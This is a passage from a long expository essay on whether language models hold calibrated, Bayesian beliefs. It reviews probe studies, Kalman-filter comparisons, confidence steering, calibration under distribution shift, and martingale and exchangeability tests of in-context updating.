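The remaining 0.08 could come from learning which states follow which. To check, Jerpelea scored only the "first dwell" of each document, the tokens before the state first changes. The ring doesn't help there because there is no earlier state to narrow down the current one. On these tokens, the student and the second control were indistinguishable, as we would expect if the student's advantage came from something like a filter's prediction step.

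The average activations for the eight states provide more evidence that the student learned the ring. At first they seemed to lie in a circle, but Jerpelea points out that this could happen if activations keep a trace of the previous state. That state is always a neighbor, so the trace would pull each average toward its neighbors. Using only first-dwell tokens removes this effect. The circle then disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but a search across all directions found a circular pattern. The true order of the states fitted this pattern better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both control models, the true order's fit was unremarkable.

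The experiment used only one ring, one teacher and one set of vectors, and it didn't test whether the student uses the decoded belief. It is still the best evidence here that a network can follow a hidden state through something like ordinary prose.

The R² of 0.49 is harder to interpret as a measure of how well the student infers the state, because the ideal observer had the teacher's exact probabilities. The student had only the text, so it should be less sure. Suppose the observer gives the true state a probability of 0.95 and the probability decoded from the student is 0.6. The difference lowers R², but 0.6 may be the right level of confidence for the student. A calibration test could show whether it is, but Jerpelea reports only R² and accuracy for the belief probe.

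### Transformers as Kalman filters

The Kalman filter is a natural comparison for continuous quantities. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) prove that for any observable linear system and any error tolerance, there is a transformer whose state estimates stay within that tolerance of the Kalman filter's at every time step.

They build this transformer by hand. Its input is the last H state estimates and observations. From each pair it computes a candidate x̃ᵢ, the estimate that one Kalman step would produce from that pair. It then averages the candidates:

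x̂ₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ · x̃ᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(−β · ‖x̃ᵢ − x̃ₜ‖²)

A Kalman filter would use the newest candidate, x̃ₜ. A large β gives almost all the weight to that candidate and to any older ones nearly equal to it. The small error left at each step doesn't build up, because the filter shrinks old errors. Halving the permitted error requires a β four times as large.

The theorem is about what a transformer can represent, and Goel and Bartlett leave open what training produces. It also covers only the estimate, because their Kalman filter has a fixed gain built into the weights and needs no variance while it runs. In the example of the object on a line, the gain was always 0.5, so a program could make the same estimates by moving its estimate by half of each innovation, without storing any uncertainty.

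*Transformers Can Solve Non-Linear and Non-Markovian Filtering Problems in Continuous Time* (2023) proves that transformers with a modified form of attention can approximate the correct posterior for a much wider class of systems.

Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, trained transformers to do the filtering for random linear systems, each with a hidden state of eight numbers. The network's input described the system and listed up to 40 noisy measurements, and the network had to predict the next one. As the number of measurements grew, the network's predictions came closer to the Kalman filter's than to those of simpler methods such as ridge regression. A version trained to output the hidden state directly showed the same trend.

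Leaving the noise levels out of the input made little difference. When Akram and Vikalo also left out the rule for how the state changes, the network did much worse, but its performance approached the Kalman filter's again when the hidden state had only two numbers. *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* (2023) also found that a trained transformer could match the Kalman filter's predictions on new linear systems, though it had trouble with systems in which the effects of past states fade slowly.

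These are good point predictions, but it is less clear whether they require a variance. Akram and Vikalo's systems differ from one another and their measurements change at every step, so no fixed gain would work. The network has to weight each measurement about as a Kalman filter would, and the filter calculates those weights from its covariance matrix. This suggests that the network computes something that serves the same purpose as that matrix.

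But the model may not compute a variance explicitly. Suppose an object stays still, and the prior and the sensor noise both have a variance of 4. The Kalman estimate after n readings is the average of the prior mean and the n readings. A program that takes this average matches the filter's estimates exactly without computing the posterior variance, though anyone who knows n can work out that it is 4/(n + 1).

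Akram and Vikalo include the covariance matrix in a step-by-step construction, which shows that a transformer could carry out the full Kalman equations. But they trained their networks on squared error and compared them with the filters by their point predictions. Squared error doesn't reward a network for reporting a variance, and a network that computed a wildly wrong variance after making its prediction would score just as well.

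### What a high R² can hide

A probe can score well by computing the posterior itself from the recent tokens, which the activations contain. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens, and varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state. The R² for the exact belief was 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 in the easy, medium and hard versions. These results are less impressive when compared with the controls. The table gives the average divergence between the decoded and exact beliefs, where lower is better.

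| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

A network with random weights did about as well as the trained one, and a probe given only the last four tokens did better than both. An untrained transformer still mixes recent tokens into each activation, and Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that it loses almost no information about them. So the R² values are not evidence that training taught these networks a posterior.

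Shai and colleagues' fractal passes one of these controls, since it was absent early in training, but they didn't probe the raw tokens. A linear probe on the raw tokens would probably do fairly well, because the sum of corrections that Piotrowski and colleagues found is a linear function of the tokens and their positions, so the probe can compute it without any network. The probe's errors would be the informative part, such as missing the difference between 0.93 and 0.82 after a long run of A's.

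It helps to test the model on a process whose hidden state can't be identified from the latest tokens alone. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compared two kinds of process in an ordinary pretrained model. In one kind the latest token nearly identifies the hidden state, and in the other the model has to combine evidence over time. It found that the model relied on different internal representations in the two cases.

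A probe may also read directions that the network does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on Shai and colleagues' trained network. They changed its activations so that a probe would read a chosen posterior, then checked whether the output changed to the prediction implied by that posterior. With an ordinary linear probe, the output hardly changed. The probe had an average squared error of only 0.00009, but it relied on directions in which the activations barely vary and which have almost no effect on the output.

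The cause is the way such probes are fitted. If we describe the activations by their uncorrelated directions of variation, the weight that a probe gives to each direction is

w = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0, so a direction with a tiny variance can get a huge weight even if it is only faintly related to the posterior. A suitable penalty prevents this.

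With a penalty of 0.1, the probe's squared error rose about 40-fold, to 0.004. But changing the activations along the probe's directions now had nearly the right effect on the output, and the error in that test fell from 0.21 to 0.002. So the most accurate probe was the worst at showing what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern when they probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years.

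This strengthens the 2024 result, because the network has directions that match the posterior and control its predictions. But Emneby and colleagues changed the activations at the end of the network, where this affects only the next token. In Mess3, changing the posterior is also the same as changing the prediction. To test whether a network passes a belief along, an experiment would have to change an earlier layer and measure the effect on later tokens, ideally for two histories, such as 01 and 10, that have the same correct next-token prediction but different posteriors.

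### Testing the uncertainty

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, came closest to testing uncertainty against an exact posterior. They gave a small transformer sequences that each came from a new five-state process and began with a description of its rules. They compared the entropy of the network's output with that of the exact Bayesian answer. The average gap was 0.000075 bits for up to 20 observations, the length used in training, and was still small, at 0.029 bits, after 50.

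This result is impressive, but it concerns the network's output, not a belief decoded from its activations. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the output was a distribution over the next observation or over the hidden state. If it was over the hidden state, the network was trained to output the posterior and didn't have to discover it. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports gaps of 0.009 to 0.12 bits for a similar network that had to infer which kind of rule produced its data.

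Agarwal and colleagues also probed for entropy. In Mamba, a linear probe on the last layer explained only 40 percent of the variation in the exact entropy, although the entropy of the model's output was off by 0.024 bits on average. Entropy isn't a linear function of the posterior, so a linear probe can miss it even when the model's uncertainty is nearly right.

No published experiment seems to apply NEES, or its counterparts for categorical states, to a posterior decoded from a language model's activations. The researchers could run such tests because they generated the hidden states themselves. For Mess3 or Jerpelea's ring, they could compare the surprisal of the true state under the decoded belief with that belief's entropy. They would first need a probe that outputs proper distributions, since linear probes can produce negative "probabilities". For linear systems, they could fit a second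 probe for the covariance matrix and compute NEES.

These tests could reveal errors that barely affect R². In Shai and colleagues' version of Mess3, the exact posterior for state A levels off at 0.989 after a long run of A's. If a probe gave 0.999 instead, its squared error against the exact posterior would be only 0.0001. But the state would be something other than A about 11 times as often as the probe predicted, and the squared error against the actual state would average about 11 times the predicted variance instead of equaling it.

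A passing result on a calibration test would also need careful interpretation, because fitting a probe to the exact posterior can make its output calibrated even if the activations contain nothing useful. In Shai and colleagues' shuffled control, the probe gave every state a probability of 1/3, which is perfectly calibrated because it is the base rate.

Researchers could make the test harder by fitting the probe on short sequences and scoring it on longer ones. Length made a large difference when Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of their network without attention in its top two layers. Its entropy was off by 0.0016 bits after 20 observations and by 1.79 bits after 50. The maximum entropy for a choice among five options is 2.32 bits.

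## Whose uncertainty a probe reports

A probe's uncertainty estimates can be well calibrated even if the language model has no uncertainty. These estimates depend on both the activations and the labels researchers used to fit the probe, and the labels alone can make the estimates well calibrated.

### Where a probe's 0.8 comes from

Suppose a model's activations contain a single feature about whether a statement is true. The feature is either on or off and matches the truth 80 percent of the time, but the model acts on it as if it were certain. When the feature is on, the model asserts the statement and gives "true" a probability of 0.99.

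A researcher now fits a logistic probe to the true labels. Of the statements that turn the feature on, 80 percent are true, and of the rest, 20 percent are true, so the probe's best outputs are 0.8 and 0.2. Let a be 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off. To give those outputs, the probe's score w·a + c has to be ln 4, or about 1.39, when the feature is on and −1.39 when it is off. Fitting therefore gives w = 2.77 and c = −1.39.

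On new statements of the same kind, the probe is perfectly calibrated. The model's own 0.99 is badly overconfident, with squared errors averaging about 20 times the predicted variance instead of matching it. The probe's 0.8 comes from the fitting procedure, which in effect counted how often the feature was right and stored the result in the probe's weights. Nothing in the activations corresponds to it. If the researcher fits the probe on harder statements, where the feature is right 60 percent of the time, the same activations will give 0.6.

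People do this with each other. If a friend always sounds certain and is right four times out of five, we can learn to give his claims a probability of 0.8, which reflects our uncertainty even though he has none.

A probe's output can vary from one question to the next without measuring the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to predict whether the model's answer will be right, and the model gets 95 percent of geography questions right but only 60 percent of questions about old film awards. The activations contain information about the topic because the prompt does. A probe that recognizes the topic can output 0.95 for geography and 0.6 for film awards. It can then be calibrated, and even predict errors on new questions, while the model may be equally sure of both kinds of answer.

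A graded target doesn't solve this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains some probes on single right-or-wrong labels and others on the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. The second target is graded, but computing it still requires an answer key.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) points out that, unlike most quantities researchers look for in the brain, uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs about the world. *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* (Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget, 2021) contrasts two approaches. One is to decode a posterior from neural activity and derive the uncertainty from it. The other is to look for features of the activity that vary with uncertainty.

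*Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude* takes the first approach with brain scans of people looking at payoffs of different sizes. The spread of the decoded distribution correlated with the decoder's error at 0.33 on scans not used for fitting. But a noisy scan also widens the decoded distribution, without making the person any less sure. Earlier studies are more convincing on this point because they found that the decoded uncertainty predicted how random and how biased people's choices were.

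Researchers would need to find a spread that the activations encode separately from the best estimate before they could attribute the uncertainty to the language model. The spread should narrow when the prompt adds good evidence and widen when the evidence conflicts. It should predict the size of errors on new data better than the wording of the question does. Changing the spread without changing the estimate should also change the model's behavior, for example by making it hedge more or ask for more information. For a yes-or-no question, the counterpart of a spread is a feature that varies by degree, unlike the on-or-off feature in the example.

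### A model reading numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding such a spread. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its output probabilities after each comma form a complete forecast of the next number, which the researchers could compare with the distribution they had used.

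After about 100 numbers, the forecast's mean and standard deviation closely matched those of the true distribution. A chart of 100 such numbers would still look ragged, so the model seems to predict a bell curve before the data clearly show one.

Sarfati and colleagues then examined the activations for two sets of lists, one with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and the other with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200. In a plot of the main directions of variation, each set formed a smooth curve, and the two curves were at right angles. Several other models showed similar curves.

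The mean and the spread aren't fully separate, though. Together they define a curved surface, and when the researchers predicted the rest of it by adding the two curves, the result was clearly inaccurate.

The probes were fitted only for the mean, and they picked the right one of nine means 87 percent of the time at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. The evidence that the model encodes the spread comes from the plots and the model's forecasts. Nobody has compared a decoded spread with the size of the model's errors.

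After seeing 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal forecaster knows the mean to within about 10. Its forecast for the next number should have a standard deviation of √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5, nearly all of which comes from randomness in the numbers rather than doubt about the mean. An encoded spread of 100 is therefore an accurate belief about how variable the numbers are, but it reveals very little about how sure the model is of the mean.

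### The switch from 300 to 700

A second experiment is more informative about doubt. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 throughout. After the change, the mean of the model's forecast moved quickly to the new value, while its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The activations followed a matching path from one region to the other. Since the numbers were no more variable than before, the extra spread looks like uncertainty about which distribution they now came from.

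Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that assumes all the numbers come from one bell curve, whose mean and variance it has to learn. Let n₁ be the count of numbers before the switch, n₂ the count after it, and t their sum. If the observer starts with only weak expectations, its forecast has approximately:

Mean = (300·n₁ + 700·n₂) / t

Standard deviation = √(100² + 400²·n₁·n₂ / t²)

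The second formula adds the variance within each group of numbers to the variance that comes from mixing the groups. This observer adapts very slowly:

| Numbers since the switch | Mean of its forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 |
| 300 | 392 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 224 |

Llama adapted much faster, and Sarfati and colleagues conclude that it doesn't behave like an ideal Bayesian observer under standard assumptions. Under those assumptions, the observer is ideal only for a source that never changes, and this source did change.

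Consider an observer that knows the mean is always either 300 or 700 and expects a switch about once in 1,000 numbers. A reading of 700 is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely if the mean is 700 as if it is 300. The first such reading raises the probability of a switch from 0.001 to about 0.75, which gives the observer's forecast a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 200. After a second reading of 700, the probability is above 0.999 and the standard deviation is back to about 100. Bayes' rule alone produces both the quick change in the mean and the temporary increase in the spread.

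Llama was much slower than that, but it hadn't been given the two means. An observer that expects changes but has to learn each new mean and spread would also need more readings. So Llama's fast adaptation rules out only one set of assumptions about the source, and doesn't show that Llama departs from Bayes' rule.

The fast adaptation doesn't show that Llama follows Bayes' rule either. A crude program that uses only the latest 50 numbers would also adapt quickly, and its spread would widen while those 50 included numbers from before and after the switch.

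A third experiment makes the crude program a less plausible explanation. The researchers alternated between the two means in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, and the model responded faster to later switches than to early ones. A program with a fixed window would respond equally fast to every switch, while an observer that learns how the source behaves should speed up. A stricter test would fix the observer's expectations about change in advance and compare its mean and spread with the model's after every number. Otherwise, researchers could probably find expectations that fit almost any response speed.

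### Why steering the mean disturbs the spread

Researchers often *steer* a model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change its output. Sarfati and colleagues averaged the last-layer activations for a mean of 300, did the same for a mean of 700, and took the difference. Adding half this difference to the activations for 300 should move the forecast to a mean of 500 and leave its standard deviation at 100. The mean moved, but the forecast became much wider.

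The activations for means between 300 and 700 lie on a curve, so a straight line between its ends leaves the curve. The activations halfway along the line are unlike any the model produces when it reads numbers with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. When the researchers steered along the curve instead of the line, the spread stayed close to 100. Steering in a straight line between two probes' directions also distorted the spread. Following the gradual change in the probes' directions worked better, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

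If steering changes the estimate and the spread together, either could cause a change in behavior, which makes it hard to show that a model uses its uncertainty. An experiment would settle the matter if it widened the spread while keeping the mean at 500 and tested whether the model made more cautious decisions. Sarfati and colleagues steered only the mean and gave their model no decisions to make.

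### Signals of confidence and error

Most work on uncertainty in language models concerns ordinary questions, where the hidden state is whether the model's answer is right. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues argued that language models "mostly know what they know". Kazei (2026) recounts in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that many researchers then fitted probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right, and reported accuracies of 80 to 90 percent. Few checked how much of this accuracy they could get from the question alone.

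Kazei ran that check on three small models, with probes that read the activations just before the answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correctness beat the best classifier using only features of the question by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. A probe that distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers beat it by 7.4 points. Kazei argues that the activations have to contain the refusal because refusing is the model's own decision, whereas correctness is a relation between the answer and the world that the model "need not represent".

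On a common set of trivia questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the probe for the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8. Kazei points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on the other two models describe no such training. If this is the cause, a model may have a usable signal of its own errors mainly because someone trained it to have one.

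Activations also tend to add less when researchers already have good measures from the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them raised the AUROC by between 0.002 and 0.06. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Comparing two answers to the same question excludes the question's influence, because its wording and difficulty are the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison early in a model's reasoning. After controlling for difficulty, it found that activations added little to predictions across different questions but could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The second result is better evidence of a signal about the answer itself.

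A probe can also beat the model's answers just because its training labels correct a bias in those answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), one very small model answered yes to every question in two tasks. Its activations may still have differed between the two kinds of question, but its threshold for answering yes was in the wrong place. Calibrating the answers raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.848 to 0.942 without a probe.

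None of this shows that models use such signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and it abstained on 28.2 percent of them. They then steered it along the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly, so the difference didn't reflect accuracy. Steering toward low confidence raised abstention to 66.5 percent, and toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent.

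This is strong evidence that the direction affects behavior, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction may partly encode a preference for the abstain option.

The signal was also a weak predictor of whether the model's answers were correct. When the model had no option to abstain, its activations at the same token position separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. As steering raised the share of questions the model answered from 33.5 to 93 percent, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. With a good confidence signal, accuracy would have been much higher when the model answered only a third of the questions. Here the model uses a signal that poorly predicts correctness, which is almost the reverse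 of the 0.8 example, where it did not use the probe's calibrated number.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces where Gemma's stated confidence comes from. It seems to form at the line break just after the answer, before the model has processed the request to rate its confidence. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a question on which the model had been less confident, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Replacing the activations at the next token had no such effect, even though a probe could predict the answer's correctness from either position. A probe alone could not have shown which position affected the stated confidence.

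The activations at the line break explained 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10 percent for measures based on the answer's token probabilities. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points out that a model that always picks its most probable answer can't detect a mistake by checking the same probabilities, because they will always rank the chosen answer first. Detecting the mistake requires a second evaluation that is at least partly independent, and the activations at the line break could supply one.

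### Calibration on new kinds of question

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fitted probes to judge medical statements from the activations of four models with two to eight billion parameters. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new statements from the same exam, in the same textbook style. But across four writing styles, their expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities they gave and how often they were right, was 0.341. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

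Rescaling the probabilities with a second set of labeled statements reduced the error to 0.135. Much of the remaining error could be noise, because each test used only about 100 statements split into ten probability bands. By my rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated probe would still show an error of around 0.1 on a test that small.

The probes also ranked statements less well on other exams. Their AUROC fell by 0.12 on one collection of medical questions and by 0.21 on another, where it was between 0.52 and 0.60. Changing the writing style lowered AUROC by only about 0.10, and changing the medical specialty lowered it by about 0.03. Mishra and colleagues tested calibration across writing styles but not across exams. A probe that barely distinguishes true from false statements can stay calibrated only if its outputs move toward the base rate, and fitting does not make them do so.

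Kazei found that how well a probe transfers to a different set of questions depends on the model. Without refitting, the Llama 3.2 3B probe kept about 81 percent of its accuracy advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the advantage of the Qwen and Gemma probes collapsed. Accuracy doesn't measure how good a probe's probabilities are, so even the Llama probe's may have been off.

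Some calibration results are more encouraging. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes its probe for correctness as reasonably calibrated, and more so in larger models. But calibration also depends on the kind of probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted several kinds to the activations of five open models, with 600 training examples in each domain. Linear probes were the best calibrated, and small neural networks did substantially worse in every domain, probably because they overfitted. All the probes used the same activations, so the extra error came from the probes.

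Labels can also make a model's output probabilities look better calibrated than they are. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's logits, the raw scores behind its output probabilities, by 4.1 to calibrate them. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.75. They chose 4.1 using 1,000 questions with known answers, so the calibration of the 0.75 comes from those answers.

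The rescaled numbers were better than the raw ones at predicting when GPT-4o would abstain, explaining 15 percent of the variation instead of 6. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that rescaling brings the numbers closer to the model's internal confidence. Another possible explanation is that the raw probabilities were crowded near 1 and spreading them out made them easier to fit.

### Consistent answers and fragile beliefs

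Another common measure of a model's confidence is how often it repeats the same answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Illusions of Confidence?* that this measure can be very misleading. They collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context to the prompts, its accuracy on these questions fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that name.

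Thirty identical answers are weaker evidence of certainty than they seem, because Xu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, below the standard 1. If a model choosing between two answers gives the right one 90 percent of the time at the standard temperature, it gives that answer about 96 percent of the time at 0.7 and has a 28 percent chance of giving it 30 times in a row.

Even a correctly reported probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The counting machine from the coin example gives heads a probability of 0.67 at both (8, 4) and (80, 40). After five tails in a row, that probability falls to 0.47 if the machine started at (8, 4), but only to 0.64 if it started at (80, 40).

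Xu and colleagues try to measure this kind of robustness by asking about related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Their *neighbor-consistency* score is:

score = p · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of right answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions (about eight on average). If a model always gets the main question and seven of eight related questions right, and gets the eighth right half the time, its score is 0.92. If it never gets the eighth right, its score is 0.

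The score does predict how well answers withstand peer pressure. Among questions that the Qwen3 model had always answered correctly, Xu and colleagues compared the 35 percent with the highest scores and the 35 percent with the lowest. Under a milder version of the pressure, accuracy fell by 17.6 percent in the high-scoring group and by 28.8 percent in the low-scoring group. Three other models showed the same pattern, although even high-scoring answers were quite vulnerable to the pressure.

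A probe for correctness might miss this difference. Before the misleading context was added, a probe that gave every answer to the 995 questions a probability of 1 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not show which answers the model would later change.

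## Whether beliefs change correctly with evidence

A model's beliefs can be well calibrated and still change incorrectly when it receives new evidence. Most tests of how language models update use output probabilities or stated beliefs, because researchers can collect these without a probe. Many of these tests use the martingale property, which requires the expected value of the updated belief, given the current belief, to equal the current belief.

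### Why changes in belief should average zero

Suppose a coin's chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After n tosses with h heads, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. Three heads in four tosses therefore give 4/6, or 2/3. If the next toss is heads, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 4/7. The observer expects heads with probability 2/3 and tails with probability 1/3, so the expected new probability is

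2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

The same holds for any claim H and any set of possible observations o:

Σₒ P(o) · P(H | o) = Σₒ P(H and o) = P(H)

The first step is the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one of the observations will occur.

If heads count as 1 and tails as 0 in the coin example, the innovation is 1/3 after heads and −2/3 after tails. The observer moves its probability by one seventh of the innovation, up 1/21 or down 2/21, as a Kalman filter with a gain of 1/7 would. If the observer could predict the direction of its next innovation, its present forecast would be wrong, and the observer should already have changed it.

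The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, called the reflection principle. If you learned that tomorrow you will give rain a probability of 0.9, you should give it 0.9 now. The principle applies only if the later belief will come from learning more and updating properly. Someone who expects to be drunk tonight, and confident of driving home safely, shouldn't adopt that confidence this afternoon.

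The martingale property also concerns a single, fixed claim. The filter for the sealed machine lowered its belief in "sound" from 0.8 to 0.74 before any evidence arrived, but those numbers describe the machine at two different times. For the later time alone, the belief is 0.74 before the filter receives the alarm reading, 0.29 if the alarm goes off and about 0.90 if it doesn't. The last two average 0.74 when weighted by the probability of each alarm outcome.

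This test is easy to pass. A system that never changes its beliefs passes, and so does one that changes them twice as much as it should. In the coin example, the second system would go from 2/3 to either 16/21 or 10/21. The expected value is still 2/3, but because the change is too large, further tosses would tend to push the belief back.

### When order should not matter

If the tosses are independent once the coin's chance of heads is fixed, only the numbers of heads and tails matter. Statisticians call a sequence *exchangeable* if all its orderings are equally probable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) explain in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that an exchangeable predictor always has the martingale property. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies that it also predicts exactly as if it had a prior over some hidden quantity and updated it by Bayes' rule. The theorem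 is about predictions, so it doesn't imply that anything inside the predictor stores a posterior.

A predictor can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. Suppose a predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and, after each coin flip, moves a quarter of the way toward 1 for heads or 0 for tails. By its own probabilities, its average change is zero. But it ends at 0.47 after heads then tails, and at 0.53 after tails then heads. Giving recent results more weight makes sense only if the coin may be swapped. Order usually carries meaning in ordinary text, so a test of exchangeability needs material in which order doesn't matter.

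### The tests of 2024

Falck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to make up results for the other 50, many times over, to decide whether to continue the trial. The made-up results contain no new information, so averaged over many runs, they shouldn't change the model's prediction for the next real patient. If they do, the model is using its own made-up data as evidence.

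Invented data can also show how sure a model is, without the use of a probe. The counting machine gives heads the same probability at (8, 4) and (80, 40). But if it generates thousands of further tosses from its own predictions, the final share of heads will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.13 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The spread is smaller in the second case because the probability rests on more evidence.

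The researchers had six models continue lists of coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, or short descriptions of patients. They checked whether the continuations stayed within the range that a Bayesian model would produce. After 50 tosses, most models passed on continuations of 25 tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Models failed more often on continuations of 100 tosses. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. The researchers tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on patient descriptions, and both failed. In two models, uncertainty also shrank too slowly as data accumulated.

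Some of the failures on long continuations may have little to do with inference. If a model has a 1 percent chance at each toss of slipping into another kind of text, it will do so in 63 percent of 100-toss continuations. Falck and colleagues mostly used short continuations for this reason.

The tests also assume a fixed source. A language model's probability for toss 52 is, by definition, the average of its probabilities after each possible toss 51, so the martingale property holds automatically for any one future toss. But the model can fail the requirement that it give tosses 51 and 52 the same probability of heads. A model that predicts the end of a run of heads will violate this requirement, yet it might still be updating correctly for a source that changes. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that these models treat such data as draws from a fixed source and update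 by Bayes' rule, but they don't rule out every Bayesian account.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are sensitive to order and ask how much this costs. They measure the cost in bits of extra surprise, where predicting a fair coin toss costs one bit. The extra cost of reading data in one arbitrary order has two parts:

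cost of one order = cost of the averaged prediction + cost of order sensitivity

For example, suppose the right probability of heads is 2/3, and a model gives 0.72 when it reads the tosses in one order and 0.61 when it reads them in another. Each prediction has an expected log loss about 0.01 bits higher than the right one. Their average, 0.665, has almost the same loss as the right one, so nearly all the excess comes from the model's sensitivity to order.

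Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. After 256 tosses, the loss on its predictions was 0.020 bits higher than on the exact Bayesian ones. When the researchers averaged its predictions over many orderings of the same tosses, the gap fell to about 0.002 bits. The averaged predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency of heads, mainly after only a few tosses, when those two differ most.

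An excess of 0.020 bits per toss is large for this task. After 256 tosses, an ideal observer loses only about 0.003 bits per toss from not knowing the coin's exact bias. By a rough calculation, the model predicted about as well as an ideal observer who had seen only 30 tosses, so it in effect failed to use most of its evidence.

The order of evidence can matter more with realistic material. With passages of evidence for factual questions, averaging over orderings reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by about 0.15 bits per token, but Llama-3.1-8B's by only about 0.014. Someone who pastes documents into a chatbot gets the answer for one ordering, so although the average may be nearly Bayesian, it isn't a belief the model holds in any single conversation.

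### Asking the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test from coins to ordinary questions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems with five answer options each. The prompt told the model to produce a long list of answers to the same question, each drawn at random from its own probabilities. Each answer stayed in the prompt, and the researchers read the model's output probabilities for the five options before each new one.

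The probabilities, averaged over many such lists, drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period of a simulation. They suggest that the model has a coherent belief all along but can't reach it immediately, and that its early answers summarize its uncertainty.

Two methods reduced the drift. The first was to ask the plain question several times in separate conversations and put the answers, called *seed answers*, in the prompt before the list began. Five seed answers removed most of the early drift. The second was to train the model so that its early predictions matched the ones it would make several answers later. This reduced the drift further in both Llama and OLMo-3-7B.

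The accuracy figures make it hard to accept that the model settles on its real belief. The table shows Llama's results on 200 CommonsenseQA questions (lower calibration error is better).

| How the researchers obtained the probabilities | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, asked once | 78% | 0.107 |
| List of answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
| List of answers, one seed | 74% | 0.152 |
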